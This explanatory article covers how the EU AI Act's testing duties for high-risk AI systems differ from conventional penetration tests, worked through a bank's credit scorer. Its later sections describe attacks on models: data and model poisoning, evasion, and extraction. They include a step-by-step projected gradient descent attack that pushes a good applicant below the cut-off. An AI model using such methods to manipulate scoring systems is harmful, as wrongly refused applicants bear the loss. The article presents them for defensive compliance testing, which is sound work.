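# Security testing of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act: robustness, fairness and transparency checks

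## High-risk AI systems and conventional security tests

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring. The Act leaves most AI systems largely unregulated. High-risk AI systems fall between these two groups and face the Act's strictest requirements, because they either serve a sensitive use, such as deciding who gets a loan, or belong to a product that could injure someone.

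Those requirements cover much more than security. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lists the risks they address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties and a lack of transparency. A conventional security test looks for weaknesses in software, networks and access controls that an attacker could exploit, so it covers only part of the risk of attacks by third parties and none of the other risks.

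### How a system becomes high-risk

Whether an AI system counts as high-risk under the Act depends on its purpose. The same statistical technique may rank songs in one product, where the Act barely applies, and loan applicants in another, where it applies in full. The European Commission's checklist, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, therefore begins with whether a product is an AI system and what its provider intends it to be used for.

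*Article 3*, in the online copy of the amended text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A spreadsheet that applies a rule somebody typed in would not normally count. A system's intended purpose is determined by the provider's instructions, technical documentation and advertising, so a company that markets a tool for screening job applicants will struggle to disclaim that use in the small print.

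Annex III of the Act lists most of the sensitive uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The entries are narrower than the headings suggest. Point 5(b) in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, so it doesn't cover a system that rates only companies. The same point exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, so it can cover one of a bank's models but not another that uses the same transactions.

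Point 4(a) covers recruitment, including targeted job advertisements, the filtering of applications and the evaluation of candidates. A recruitment tool is still covered if a human makes the final decision. In one example from the European Commission, recruiters may override a tool's ranking of candidates. The Commission still treats the tool as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision and could exclude candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities.

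In biometrics, the list includes remote identification (picking a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database), emotion recognition, and systems that sort people by sensitive traits inferred from their bodies or behaviour. It excludes one-to-one verification, where a system only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it.

*Article 6*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts a system on the Annex III list from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning before the system reaches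 the market and must register the system. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate such things as their work performance or economic situation. Credit scoring does this, so a system that scores individuals seems unlikely to qualify.

An AI system can also be classed as high-risk under the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, which cover medical devices, for instance. The system must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment on health or safety grounds, meaning a check by an outside body before sale. The European Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

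The European Union narrowed this route in 2026. A component that only assists the user, improves performance or adds convenience does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendments also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the Act's requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

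Official guidance on classification is late and still in draft. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's commentary, the consultation closed on 23 July after an extension, and the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines will not become law when adopted, since the general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), describes them as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union. A provider may depart from them but would be wise to record its reasons.

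### Providers, deployers and affected persons

The Act assigns duties by role. The provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional capacity. A bank that builds a credit scorer and runs it on its own customers is both provider and deployer, and has both sets of duties. A bank that buys a finished scorer sold under a software company's name is normally only the deployer.

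The affected person is the person the decision concerns, such as the loan applicant. The Act uses the term but does not define it in Article 3. Affected persons have no duties under the high-risk rules and usually have no access to the system, so they depend on what the provider tested and what the deployer tells them.

Providers of high-risk AI systems often rely on a supplier for a model, tool or service. The amended Article 25 requires the provider and supplier to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. This matters for testing because a provider cannot properly test a component that only the supplier may examine.

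### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules are law, but most of them do not apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed that date. The rules on classification, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. For Annex I systems, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, describes a law that applies in part and will take full effect in 2028.

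The legislators postponed the date because the technical standards for providers, other guidance and the setting up of national supervisory authorities were all late. They believed that keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs by more than they could justify.

If a high-risk system is placed on the market or put into service before the date the high-risk rules start to apply to it, it is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. If one unit meets that date, the exemption also covers every later unit of the same type and model. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

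A private bank could therefore put a credit-scoring system into service in November 2027 and run it for years outside the high-risk requirements without changing its design. But credit models seldom go unchanged for that long. A recital of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which in the main case means a change that the first conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance. A system from before the deadline will usually have had no such assessment, so it is unclear whether routine retraining on fresh data would count as a significant change.

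### What a conventional security test does

Security testing is much older than the AI Act, and its method comes from professional practice. It aims to protect three properties. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read information, such as a loan applicant's bank statements. Integrity means nobody can alter data or software without authority, for instance by editing the income on an applicant's file. Availability means the system works when users need it. An attacker who floods a bank's server until the application page stops loading damages availability but may leave the other two properties intact.

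The main kind of security test is the penetration test, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Suppose a bank commissions one for the software around its credit scorer. The bank and the testers first agree on the scope. They list the servers, web pages, programming interfaces and accounts that the testers may attack, set the dates, and rule out anything too dangerous to try on a live system. They put this in writing because breaking into a computer without permission is a crime.

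They also need a threat model, which describes who might attack, what that person wants and what access they start with. A fraudster who has only the public application form poses a different problem from a resentful employee with a password. The threat model also helps determine how much the testers are told in advance. They may start with no inside information, with an ordinary customer's login or with the source code.

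Then they search for weaknesses. Scanning programs compare the software on each server with public catalogues of known flaws, while the testers probe by hand for what scanners tend to miss, such as a forgotten test account or a page that doesn't check who is requesting it. For example, if the web address of each applicant's file ends in a number, a tester might log in as one applicant, change the last digit, and open another applicant's file. This step, called exploitation, shows whether a suspected weakness is real. Testers often combine several small weaknesses to see how far an intruder could get, and stop once they have proof.

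Testers rate the severity of each finding. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public scale from 0 to 10 that combines how easily an attacker can exploit a weakness with how badly this would harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. Scores of 9 and above count as critical. Any bank would consider the open file page serious, because a single ordinary login exposes every applicant's finances. The testers' report gives the steps to reproduce each finding, the evidence and a suggested repair. In this case, the developers add the missing check and the testers repeat the attack. If it no longer works, they close the finding.

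A penetration test usually lasts days or weeks, so a clean report means only that the testers found no way in during that time. The individual findings are unusually reliable, though, because testers can confirm each one directly, for example by opening another customer's file. Each fault also has a specific location where a programmer can fix it.

### How a trained model can fail without a bug

A trained model often has no such place. Ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer, whereas a model follows a formula whose general form its developers chose and whose numbers, called parameters, are set by training. The developers supply past cases with known outcomes, such as old loans and whether each borrower repaid. A training program compares the formula's predictions with those outcomes, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

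A toy version fits on two lines. Let *m* be an applicant's monthly income in thousands of euros and *d* the number of months in the past year in which the account was overdrawn. Suppose that training has produced this formula for *p*, the estimated probability that the applicant will repay:

*z* = −1 + *m* − 0.5*d*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

An applicant with an income of 3,000 euros a month and two overdrawn months has *z* = 1 and *p* of about 0.73. If the lender approves everyone at 0.70 or above, this applicant gets the loan. With three overdrawn months, *z* drops to 0.5 and *p* to about 0.62, so the lender rejects the application. Real scorers use many more inputs, and often formulas too complex to read at a glance, but they also turn numbers into a score by arithmetic.

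Suppose that the third overdrawn month never happened and a data supplier reported it by mistake. A deserving applicant then loses the loan even though the code calculated correctly, every password and access check worked, and no intruder reached the system.

The parameters can also be wrong for some people from the start. If the old loans included few self-employed borrowers, the model may score them inaccurately and penalize irregular income without good reason. A model may also learn a coincidence in its training data, or a pattern that held for last decade's borrowers but has since faded. Somebody who works out how the formula responds can arrange their account to score just above the cut-off without breaking into any system. In none of these cases could a programmer point to a faulty line of code. Fixing the problem often requires retraining on different data, which can change everyone's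 scores, including those of people the old model treated correctly.

### The example: a bank's credit scorer

Suppose a bank has developed a scorer for personal loans to use on its own applicants, which makes the bank both provider and deployer. The scorer falls under point 5(b) of Annex III. The bank will put it into service after 2 December 2027, so the high-risk rules apply from the first day.

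The scorer calculates each applicant's score from the application form and a feed of transaction data (salary payments, rent, overdrafts) supplied by an outside company. The bank approves applicants whose scores reach a cut-off. The feed includes information that the form does not, but the bank does not control it. An error, outage or tampering at the supplier can reach the model as input that looks normal. The feed arguably counts as a service under Article 25, in which case the bank and its supplier will need the written agreement on information and access.

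The bank has set aside a test set of 1,000 past applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. The groups differ in a trait such as sex. None of the applicants appeared in the training data, because the Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation of the system. All 1,000 repaid their loans, so each refusal is a mistake and adds 0.2 percentage points to that group's error rate.

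This simple test set contains no defaulters, so the bank cannot use it to measure how often the scorer would approve people who will not repay. A scorer that approved everybody would get full marks. The set also excludes applicants the bank turned away, since they never had a loan to repay.

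## What the Act requires to be tested, and how this differs from a conventional security test

The duty to test a high-risk AI system comes mainly from two paragraphs of Article 9, which covers risk management. They are law, and the Digital Omnibus did not change them, but like the other rules for high-risk systems they will apply to the bank only from December 2027.

### The testing duty in Article 9

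Article 9(6) requires providers to test high-risk systems to identify the most suitable risk management measures, to ensure that the systems perform consistently for their intended purpose, and to ensure that they are "in compliance with the requirements set out in this Section" (European Commission, *Article 9*).

The duty is broad because "this Section" means Section 2 of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15), which covers risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider that tests only for security leaves most of these requirements untested, even if the system passes.

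The first purpose affects the timing of the tests, which can only help the bank choose safeguards if they start while it can still change the design. Suppose the transaction feed fails for an hour. The scorer could refuse everyone, score applicants on the form alone, or pass them to a loan officer. The bank can simulate the outage, count the wrong refusals under each option and choose on that basis, but a week before launch is too late to do this properly.

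The word "ensure" is harder to take literally, because a test examines only a sample of cases and can't guarantee how the system will treat the next applicant. Some requirements in the Section, such as the duty to keep technical documentation up to date, don't concern the system's behaviour, so there is no error rate to measure. The sensible reading is that a provider measures the system where a requirement concerns behaviour, and inspects documents and procedures for the rest. Article 9 does not make this distinction, so a cautious provider would record how it checked each requirement.

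Article 9(8) requires a provider to test the system before it goes on the market or into service, and earlier in development as appropriate. The provider must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A metric is the quantity the tester measures, such as the share of applicants who would repay but whom the scorer refuses. A threshold is the value that the metric must reach or stay below.

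Setting the threshold before the test prevents the bank from cheating by choosing one to fit the result. Suppose the bank sets a limit of 10%, and the scorer then refuses 104 of the 1,000 applicants in the test set, all of whom repaid. The scorer fails, at 10.4%. If the bank had seen the result first, it could have set the limit at 11% and reported a pass.

The Act does not define "probabilistic". The word could mean that the threshold is a rate, since any scorer will misjudge some people. It could also mean that the provider must allow for chance in the sample. A scorer that wrongly refuses 11% of all repaying applicants would still meet a 10% limit in about one in six random samples of 1,000 such applicants. On the second reading, the bank would have to show that the true rate is very probably within the limit, and a narrow pass on one test set wouldn't be enough.

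Article 9 also sets the scope of the testing. The provider has to consider both proper use and foreseeable misuse, such as loan officers approving whatever the scorer recommends without opening the file. It also has to consider whether the system is likely to harm minors or other vulnerable groups. But the article only covers risks that design, development or technical information could reasonably reduce. The bank's interest rates may hurt borrowers, for example, but changing the scorer would not fix that. The article also allows tests in real-world conditions, under the rules of Article 60. It does not specify who must carry out the tests, so a provider can presumably hire outsiders, though it remains responsible for compliance.

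### Which check comes from which article

Articles 9 and 10 both apply to bias. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. That duty concerns data, but a scorer can also treat groups differently because of its formula or cut-off, even if the bank chose the data carefully. The case for testing the scorer's decisions therefore also rests on Article 9, which covers risks to fundamental rights whatever their source.

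The first four paragraphs of the European Commission's *Article 15* deal with accuracy and with resilience to errors and faults, and only the fifth sets out the cybersecurity requirements. The table lists the main checks, with the bank's scorer as the example.

| Check | Legal basis | Question for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias | Articles 9 and 10 | Does the scorer refuse repaying applicants in one group more often than in the other? |
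| Documentation and logs | Articles 11 and 12 | Can someone trace a decision back to the model version that produced it? |
| Information for deployers | Article 13 | Can loan officers tell from the instructions what a score means and when to distrust it? |
| Human oversight | Article 14 | Do loan officers notice a wrong score, and can they override it? |
| Accuracy | Article 15(1) and (3) | How often is the scorer right, and do the instructions give that figure? |
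| Robustness without an attacker | Article 15(4) | What happens if the transaction feed is late, incomplete or wrong? |
| Resistance to attacks | Article 15(5) | Can anyone manipulate the score, corrupt the training data or extract it? |
| Explanations for affected persons | Article 86 | Do the reasons the bank gives a refused applicant match what the scorer did? |

The last row differs from the others. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rest on the output of an Annex III system. The deployer owes this explanation, and the article is in Chapter IX, outside the Section that Article 9(6) covers. A software company that sells a scorer to banks therefore has no express duty to test the explanations those banks will later give.

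Articles 13 and 14 require the provider to check whether deployers can interpret the scores, and a bank that can't interpret a score can hardly explain it. The bank in the example is both provider and deployer, so skipping the check because it falls outside Article 9 would be unwise.

### Two attempts to turn the articles into test items

The articles are still too general to hand to a tester. Two research groups have broken them down further, with rather different aims.

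*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists 66 activities that an assessor could carry out to verify that a system meets the Act's requirements. The paper groups the Act's duties under eleven headings. Seven come from the EU's earlier ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and the other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The researchers split these into 48 sub-requirements and searched standards, data protection law, an auditors' manual and the research literature for recognised ways to verify each one.

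Only 13 of the 66 activities are labelled as tests, which measure the system under stated conditions. The other 53 are labelled as controls, which concern procedures and safeguards. Five of the tests concern technical robustness, including stress tests and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Two concern fairness, and two concern explanations of the model's output.

The number of tests is small partly because of how the activities are labelled. All seven activities for human oversight are labelled as controls, even the one to confirm that an operator can take over from the system at any time, which is most obviously done by testing. The list also goes beyond Articles 8 to 15 in places, for example by including an independent ethics committee and the tracking of energy use. It sets no thresholds, so a provider would still have to decide what counts as a pass.

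The group tried the list on a system that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on the networks inside vehicles. Some entries describe completed work, such as tests with synthetic attacks and heavy simulated traffic. Others describe what the developers ought to do, such as watching for changes in the traffic over time. The entry on data bias concerns the balance of the attack data, not groups of people. That makes sense for a system that analyzes network traffic, but the case therefore provides little evidence of how the list would work for a credit scorer.

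In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the Act's text concerns risks specific to AI. The researchers, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, treated each numbered point in Articles 8 to 15 as a separate requirement and split any that contained several instances of "shall", "must" or "may". This produced 111 candidate requirements. They removed 24 that impose no duty of their own on a provider or deployer, such as permissions and introductory phrases, which left 87.

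Four raters then sorted the 87 into three categories. Each rater also stated their confidence, and more confident votes counted for more. The table shows the outcome.

| Article | Requirements | AI-specific risk | Process | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9: Risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10: Data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11: Technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12: Record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
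| 13: Information for deployers | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14: Human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15: Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 27 | 40 | 20 |

The raters also noted the risk they saw behind each requirement. Two researchers merged these notes into 40 risk sources, of which 17 concern data, 13 concern how people work with the system, and 10 concern technical weaknesses. Only six of the 40 are about attacks on the system, all from Article 15. Another three concern leaks, misuse or unauthorised access involving sensitive data. Even if those three count as security, 31 of the 40 fall outside it.

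These counts are less precise than they look. The raters' overall agreement was 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, but it dropped to 0.61 for AI-specific risk, the category that matters most here. All four raters had a background in AI engineering or research and worked for the same institution. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the raters' agreement shows they applied the categories consistently, not that they read the law correctly. The raters also used the original Act, and the Omnibus has since moved the rules behind the three sensitive-data risks from Article 10 to a new Article 4a.

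A provider also shouldn't treat the 40 risks as a complete checklist, because Article 9 requires it to look for all known and reasonably foreseeable risks. The researchers found no explicit mention of distribution shift, where the data a system receives in use differs from its training data. This is an obvious risk for a credit-scoring system trained on last decade's borrowers.

The two studies differ most on human oversight. Schnitzer and colleagues classed eight of the twelve requirements in Article 14 as directly about AI risk, more than in any article except Article 10. Buscemi and colleagues, however, found no activity for Article 14 that they would call a test. A bank that followed the Buscemi list could document its override procedure well without knowing whether its loan officers ever catch a bad score.

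### Whether fairness and explanations count as security

Security teams will probably have to do many of these checks, but the text of the Act doesn't support treating fairness and explanations as part of "security testing". Some guidance written for those teams has encouraged this reading. The *AI Testing Guide* from OWASP, a non-profit best known for its work on web security, lists tests for biased content and explainability alongside tests for model theft. According to *OWASP AI Testing Guide Explained*, a summary by the training company Practical DevSecOps, the guide's philosophy is that security is not enough and trustworthiness is the real objective, which may be good advice.

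Article 15(5) requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. If a bank's credit-scoring system refuses too many people in group B because of how the bank trained it, no third party has exploited a vulnerability.

The Act doesn't prescribe a penetration test by name for high-risk systems. By contrast, Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, those with "systemic risk", to conduct and document adversarial testing, as CMS's *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence* explains. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026), from the security company NVISO, calls security testing of high-risk systems "a legal expectation". This seems right, since Article 9(6) requires tests of compliance with Article 15, but the provider chooses the method. *Article 15 —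 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, guidance from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, suggests penetration tests and vulnerability scans as evidence, which reflects good practice rather than the wording of the law.

The European standards bodies also treat security as a separate subject. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is the draft of prEN 18282, a standard intended to support Article 15(5). The bodies sent it out for comment in May 2026 and may still change it. The draft covers attacks specific to AI, such as poisoning and adversarial examples, and includes clauses on testing for them. It excludes conventional security for the computers and networks that the AI system runs on, and it doesn't replace requirements on data governance, human oversight or fundamental rights. If the bank's scorer passed every test in the draft, the bank still wouldn't know whether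 a stranger could open applicants' files or whether the scorer favours group A.

The Omnibus is further evidence that the legislators see cybersecurity as separable from the other requirements. It adds a shortcut for high-risk systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. A system that meets certain conditions of that law counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but its provider must still meet the requirements on accuracy, robustness and bias. The shortcut probably won't help the bank, which keeps its scorer in-house, because the Cyber Resilience Act concerns products that companies supply to others.

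Some classic security findings also don't fit Article 15(5) well. The penetration tester who changed one digit in a web address and read another applicant's file found a serious breach, which data protection law requires the bank to guard against. But the breach doesn't alter the scorer's use, outputs or performance, so it is arguably outside the core duty in Article 15(5). If the tester could also change the income in that file, the article would clearly apply.

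### How the tests differ in practice

A penetration test assumes an attacker with a goal, but most of the Act's checks do not. A deserving applicant loses the loan whether the supplier reports a third overdrawn month by mistake or because someone sabotaged the data. Someone testing the scorer's robustness therefore bases test cases on what normally goes wrong with bank data, rather than on what an intruder would try, and may learn more from the supplier's error logs than from a list of hacking techniques.

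The harm usually falls on different people too. The draft of prEN 18282 links cybersecurity risk to harm to an organisation, although its introduction says attacks can also harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 9 is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the bank wrongly refuses a loan, it loses some interest, but the applicant may lose a car and the job that depended on it. The usual severity scores for security flaws don't measure the applicant's loss.

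A tester can prove that a security flaw exists by opening one protected file, but one wrongly refused applicant proves very little, because every credit scorer makes mistakes. The tester has to measure how many it makes and which applicants they affect. The toy formula gives the same applicant the same score every time, so Practical DevSecOps' contrast between software that fails deterministically and AI that fails probabilistically is a little misleading here. The formula's failures form a rate because applicants differ. The tester therefore needs a sample that resembles the bank's real applicants, and repeating one case a hundred times would add nothing.

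A security finding closes once the developers have repaired the flaw, but a high error rate is rarely so simple to fix. Article 9(5) requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, to control those it can't eliminate, and to give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The bank might retrain the model, send borderline cases to a loan officer, or warn staff that scores for the self-employed are less reliable. None of these will bring the error rate to zero, so the bank has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which a penetration tester seldom has to do after a successful repair.

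Someone with the right access can repeat the steps in a security report in minutes, but a claim that the scorer wrongly refuses 8% of repaying applicants means little without the test data, the model version, the definition of a wrong refusal, the threshold for passing and the date the bank set it. If any of these is missing, a later reader can't tell whether the system met the original threshold or the bank changed the threshold to make it pass.

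A penetration test ends on the date in the contract, but a provider's responsibility under the Act continues after release. Article 9(8) requires testing before the system is placed on the market or put into service. Risk management must then continue throughout the system's life and account for data from its use, and Article 15(1) requires consistent accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout. The Act sets no fixed interval for repeating the tests, but a bank that never repeated them would struggle to show that its scoring system still performs as it did at launch.

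Testing for attacks on the model itself has features of both kinds of test. It needs an attacker, as a penetration test does, but testers often report the result as a rate, such as the share of applicants whose score an attacker could push over the cut-off, and the fix may well be to retrain the model.

### The case for one test programme

Article 9(4) requires providers to consider how their measures for the Act's different requirements affect one another, and a fix for one problem can easily cause another. The legal separation between security and fairness is therefore not a reason for separate teams to test them in isolation.

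The toy formula from the previous section, with its cut-off of 0.70, shows how. Suppose the lender fears that applicants will borrow money from friends to inflate their average income for a month or two. As a defence, it replaces average monthly income with the applicant's lowest monthly income, without retraining the model. An employee who earns 3,000 euros every month and has two overdrawn months still scores 0.73 and gets the loan. A self-employed designer with the same average income and number of overdrawn months, but only 2,000 euros in the lowest month, drops from 0.73 to 0.50 and is refused. The security tester would report that the trick no longer works. Only a bias test on the new version would show whether the change disadvantages one group more than others, as it might if more of that group were self-employed.

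The Act allows a joint approach. The European Commission's *Article 8* lets makers of products under certain Annex I laws build the Act's testing and reporting into their existing procedures. Article 9(10) gives a similar option to providers that must run internal risk management under other EU laws, which should include banks. Among security guidance, OWASP's *General controls* distinguishes risks to AI, such as attacks, from risks by AI, such as unfairness, but recommends a single programme for both.

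For the bank, this would mean writing one plan, running all the tests on one fixed version of the scorer, and, after any change to the model, reviewing every result the change could affect. The thresholds and results should still stay separate. If the bank combined them into one trustworthiness score, excellent resistance to attack could offset a wide gap between groups A and B. That would conflict with Article 9(5), which requires the provider to judge both the remaining risk from each hazard and the total remaining risk acceptable.

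## Testing resistance to deliberate attacks on the model

Article 15(5) is the requirement closest to what security testers already do, because it covers deliberate attacks. Like Article 9, it is law but does not bind the bank yet. The 2026 amendments did not change its wording (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending regulation). The European standard that should specify the tests is still a draft, so most of the methods below come from research and professional practice.

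### Five attacks and five responses

Article 15(5) begins with a general requirement that high-risk AI systems be resilient against unauthorised third parties. In the European Commission's copy, the last sentence lists five AI-specific problems that a provider's technical measures must address.

| Problem | What the attacker does | Example for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Tampers with training data | Adds invented borrowers who always repay, so that the scorer learns to trust applicants like them |
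| Model poisoning | Tampers with a pre-trained component | Publishes a free tool for sorting bank transactions that deliberately misreads one payee |
| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | Changes an input so that the model makes a mistake | Alters the transaction feed so that a good applicant scores below the cut-off |
| Confidentiality attacks | Extracts protected information | Submits many applications to reconstruct the scoring formula |
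| Model flaws | Exploits a weakness in the model or its software | Leaves a field blank because the scorer treats blank as zero |

"Model flaws", the last entry, are the hardest to test. A flaw is a weakness rather than an attack, and every model has some. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) criticises the term as vague. It becomes a catch-all under AESIA's *Cybersecurity guideline* (2025), non-binding guidance from Spain's AI supervisory agency, which applies it to both defects in the model itself and mistakes in connecting it to other software.

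The article also calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. If someone lowers the incomes in the bank's transaction feed, a scorer trained to react less to small income changes might prevent some of the harm, and an alert for overnight drops in average income might detect the tampering. The bank would respond by suspending automatic refusals, and resolve the incident by obtaining correct data and rescoring everyone affected. The draft standard prEN 18282, from CEN-CENELEC, defines "control" as limiting, containing or managing the consequences over time. A permanent rule that a loan officer reviews every refusal just below the cut-off would probably qualify.

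These measures need different tests. Attacking the scorer shows how well prevention works, but not whether anyone would notice the attack. To test detection, the bank could tamper with 200 records in a trial feed, then count the alerts on those records and the false alarms on untouched ones. It could also time how long staff take to suspend automatic refusals.

The provider must include these measures only "where appropriate". For example, a bank that trains its scoring model without pre-trained components has little reason to test for model poisoning. The general duty of resilience has no such qualifier, so a provider that leaves out a measure still needs a reason why the system is resilient without it. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act requires an "appropriate" level of resilience without defining it.

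### Where security ends and robustness begins

Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, but the Act separates the two. Nolte and colleagues read "robustness" in Article 15(4) as covering unintentional disturbances, and "cybersecurity" in Article 15(5) as covering resistance to attacks, which researchers call adversarial robustness.

Random errors and deliberate attacks need separate tests. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) makes the general point that evidence of robustness to one type of change does not establish robustness to another. A scorer could handle thousands of random errors well and still fail on a few chosen by an attacker.

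### Whether a dishonest applicant is an "unauthorised third party"

An intruder who alters the transaction feed is clearly an unauthorised third party. It is less clear whether an applicant who overstates their income on the form is one, because the bank invited them to fill it in.

The narrow reading relies on the word "unauthorised", which would add very little if it covered everyone who submits a misleading input. Recital 76 of the Act, the source of CEN-CENELEC's definition of cybersecurity for AI systems, instead uses the word "malicious" to describe third parties. That word fits a fraudster well, but not someone who tidied up an account before applying and then reported it truthfully.

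The broad reading is more convincing. The bank authorises applicants to provide true information, not to change the score by exploiting a weakness. The article also lists adversarial examples without any condition on who creates them, and attackers usually deliver them through an input channel they may lawfully use. Excluding customers would leave out many of the most likely attackers. AESIA takes this view in its guide, which describes attacks by users, "legitimate or not", and extends the idea of an unauthorised third party to staff who act outside their role. One of its worked examples is a system for granting public aid, where an applicant might enter a malicious pattern of data to obtain money. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) likewise refers to manipulation by "users or third parties" in connection with Article 15.

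No court has settled this question, and the rule does not apply yet. That hardly affects the bank's test plan, because Article 9 requires the bank to consider foreseeable misuse, and lying about income must be among the most foreseeable kinds in banking. If an applicant tidies up an account by actually paying off an overdraft, however, a higher score may be correct. The bank should treat such a change as an attack only if it raises the score without making repayment more likely, as when a friend lends the applicant the money for a week.

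### How an adversarial test works

The tester starts with a threat model, as in a penetration test. In a white-box test, the attacker knows the formula and its parameters. In a black-box test, they see only the system's answers, and a grey-box test falls between the two. The threat model also states which fields the attacker can alter and how many attempts they get. The tester then limits the changes, for example by allowing reported income to move by at most 200 euros. Without such a limit, the test is trivial, because anyone can get an applicant refused by reporting an income of zero.

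For each applicant who gets the correct decision from the scorer, the tester searches the permitted changes for one that makes the decision wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of all test applicants whose decision is correct and stays correct under every permitted change. In practice, the tester counts the correctly scored applicants for whom the search found no such change.

For models with smooth formulas, a standard search method is projected gradient descent, which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) popularised in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It repeats one step:

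*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)) )

- *x*ₜ is the applicant's data after *t* steps, starting from the true data *x*₀.
- *y* is the correct outcome, here "repaid".
- *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. For a borrower who repaid, a common choice is *L* = −ln *p*, where *p* is the predicted probability of repayment.
- ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each input increases.
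- sign keeps only the direction, +1 or −1 for each input (or 0 if the input has no effect).
- α is the size of the step.
- Π is the projection. If a step has gone beyond the permitted changes, it moves the data back to the nearest permitted point.

Consider an attack on the toy formula from the first section, *z* = −1 + *m* − 0.5*d*. An applicant with a monthly income *m* of 3 (3,000 euros) and *d* = 2 overdrawn months has *p* of about 0.73, above the cut-off of 0.70. The loss rises when income falls or overdrawn months increase, so the signs are −1 for *m* and +1 for *d*. Suppose the step size α is 0.1 and the attacker can change each input by at most 0.2. The first step gives *m* = 2.9 and *d* = 2.1, and *p* drops to just over 0.70. The second gives *m* = 2.8 and *d* = 2.2, *p* drops to 0.67, and the scorer refuses a good applicant. A third step would exceed the 0.2 limit, so the projection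 would cancel it.

### Why credit records need realistic limits

The attack above is unrealistic because it sets the number of months overdrawn in a year to 2.2, and that number must be whole. Researchers developed these methods largely on images, where a tiny change to any pixel still produces a valid picture. Credit data contains whole numbers and categories, as well as facts that an attacker can't change, such as a date of birth that the bank has checked. Its fields also depend on each other. The number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts, and the loan amount, interest rate and term determine the monthly instalment.

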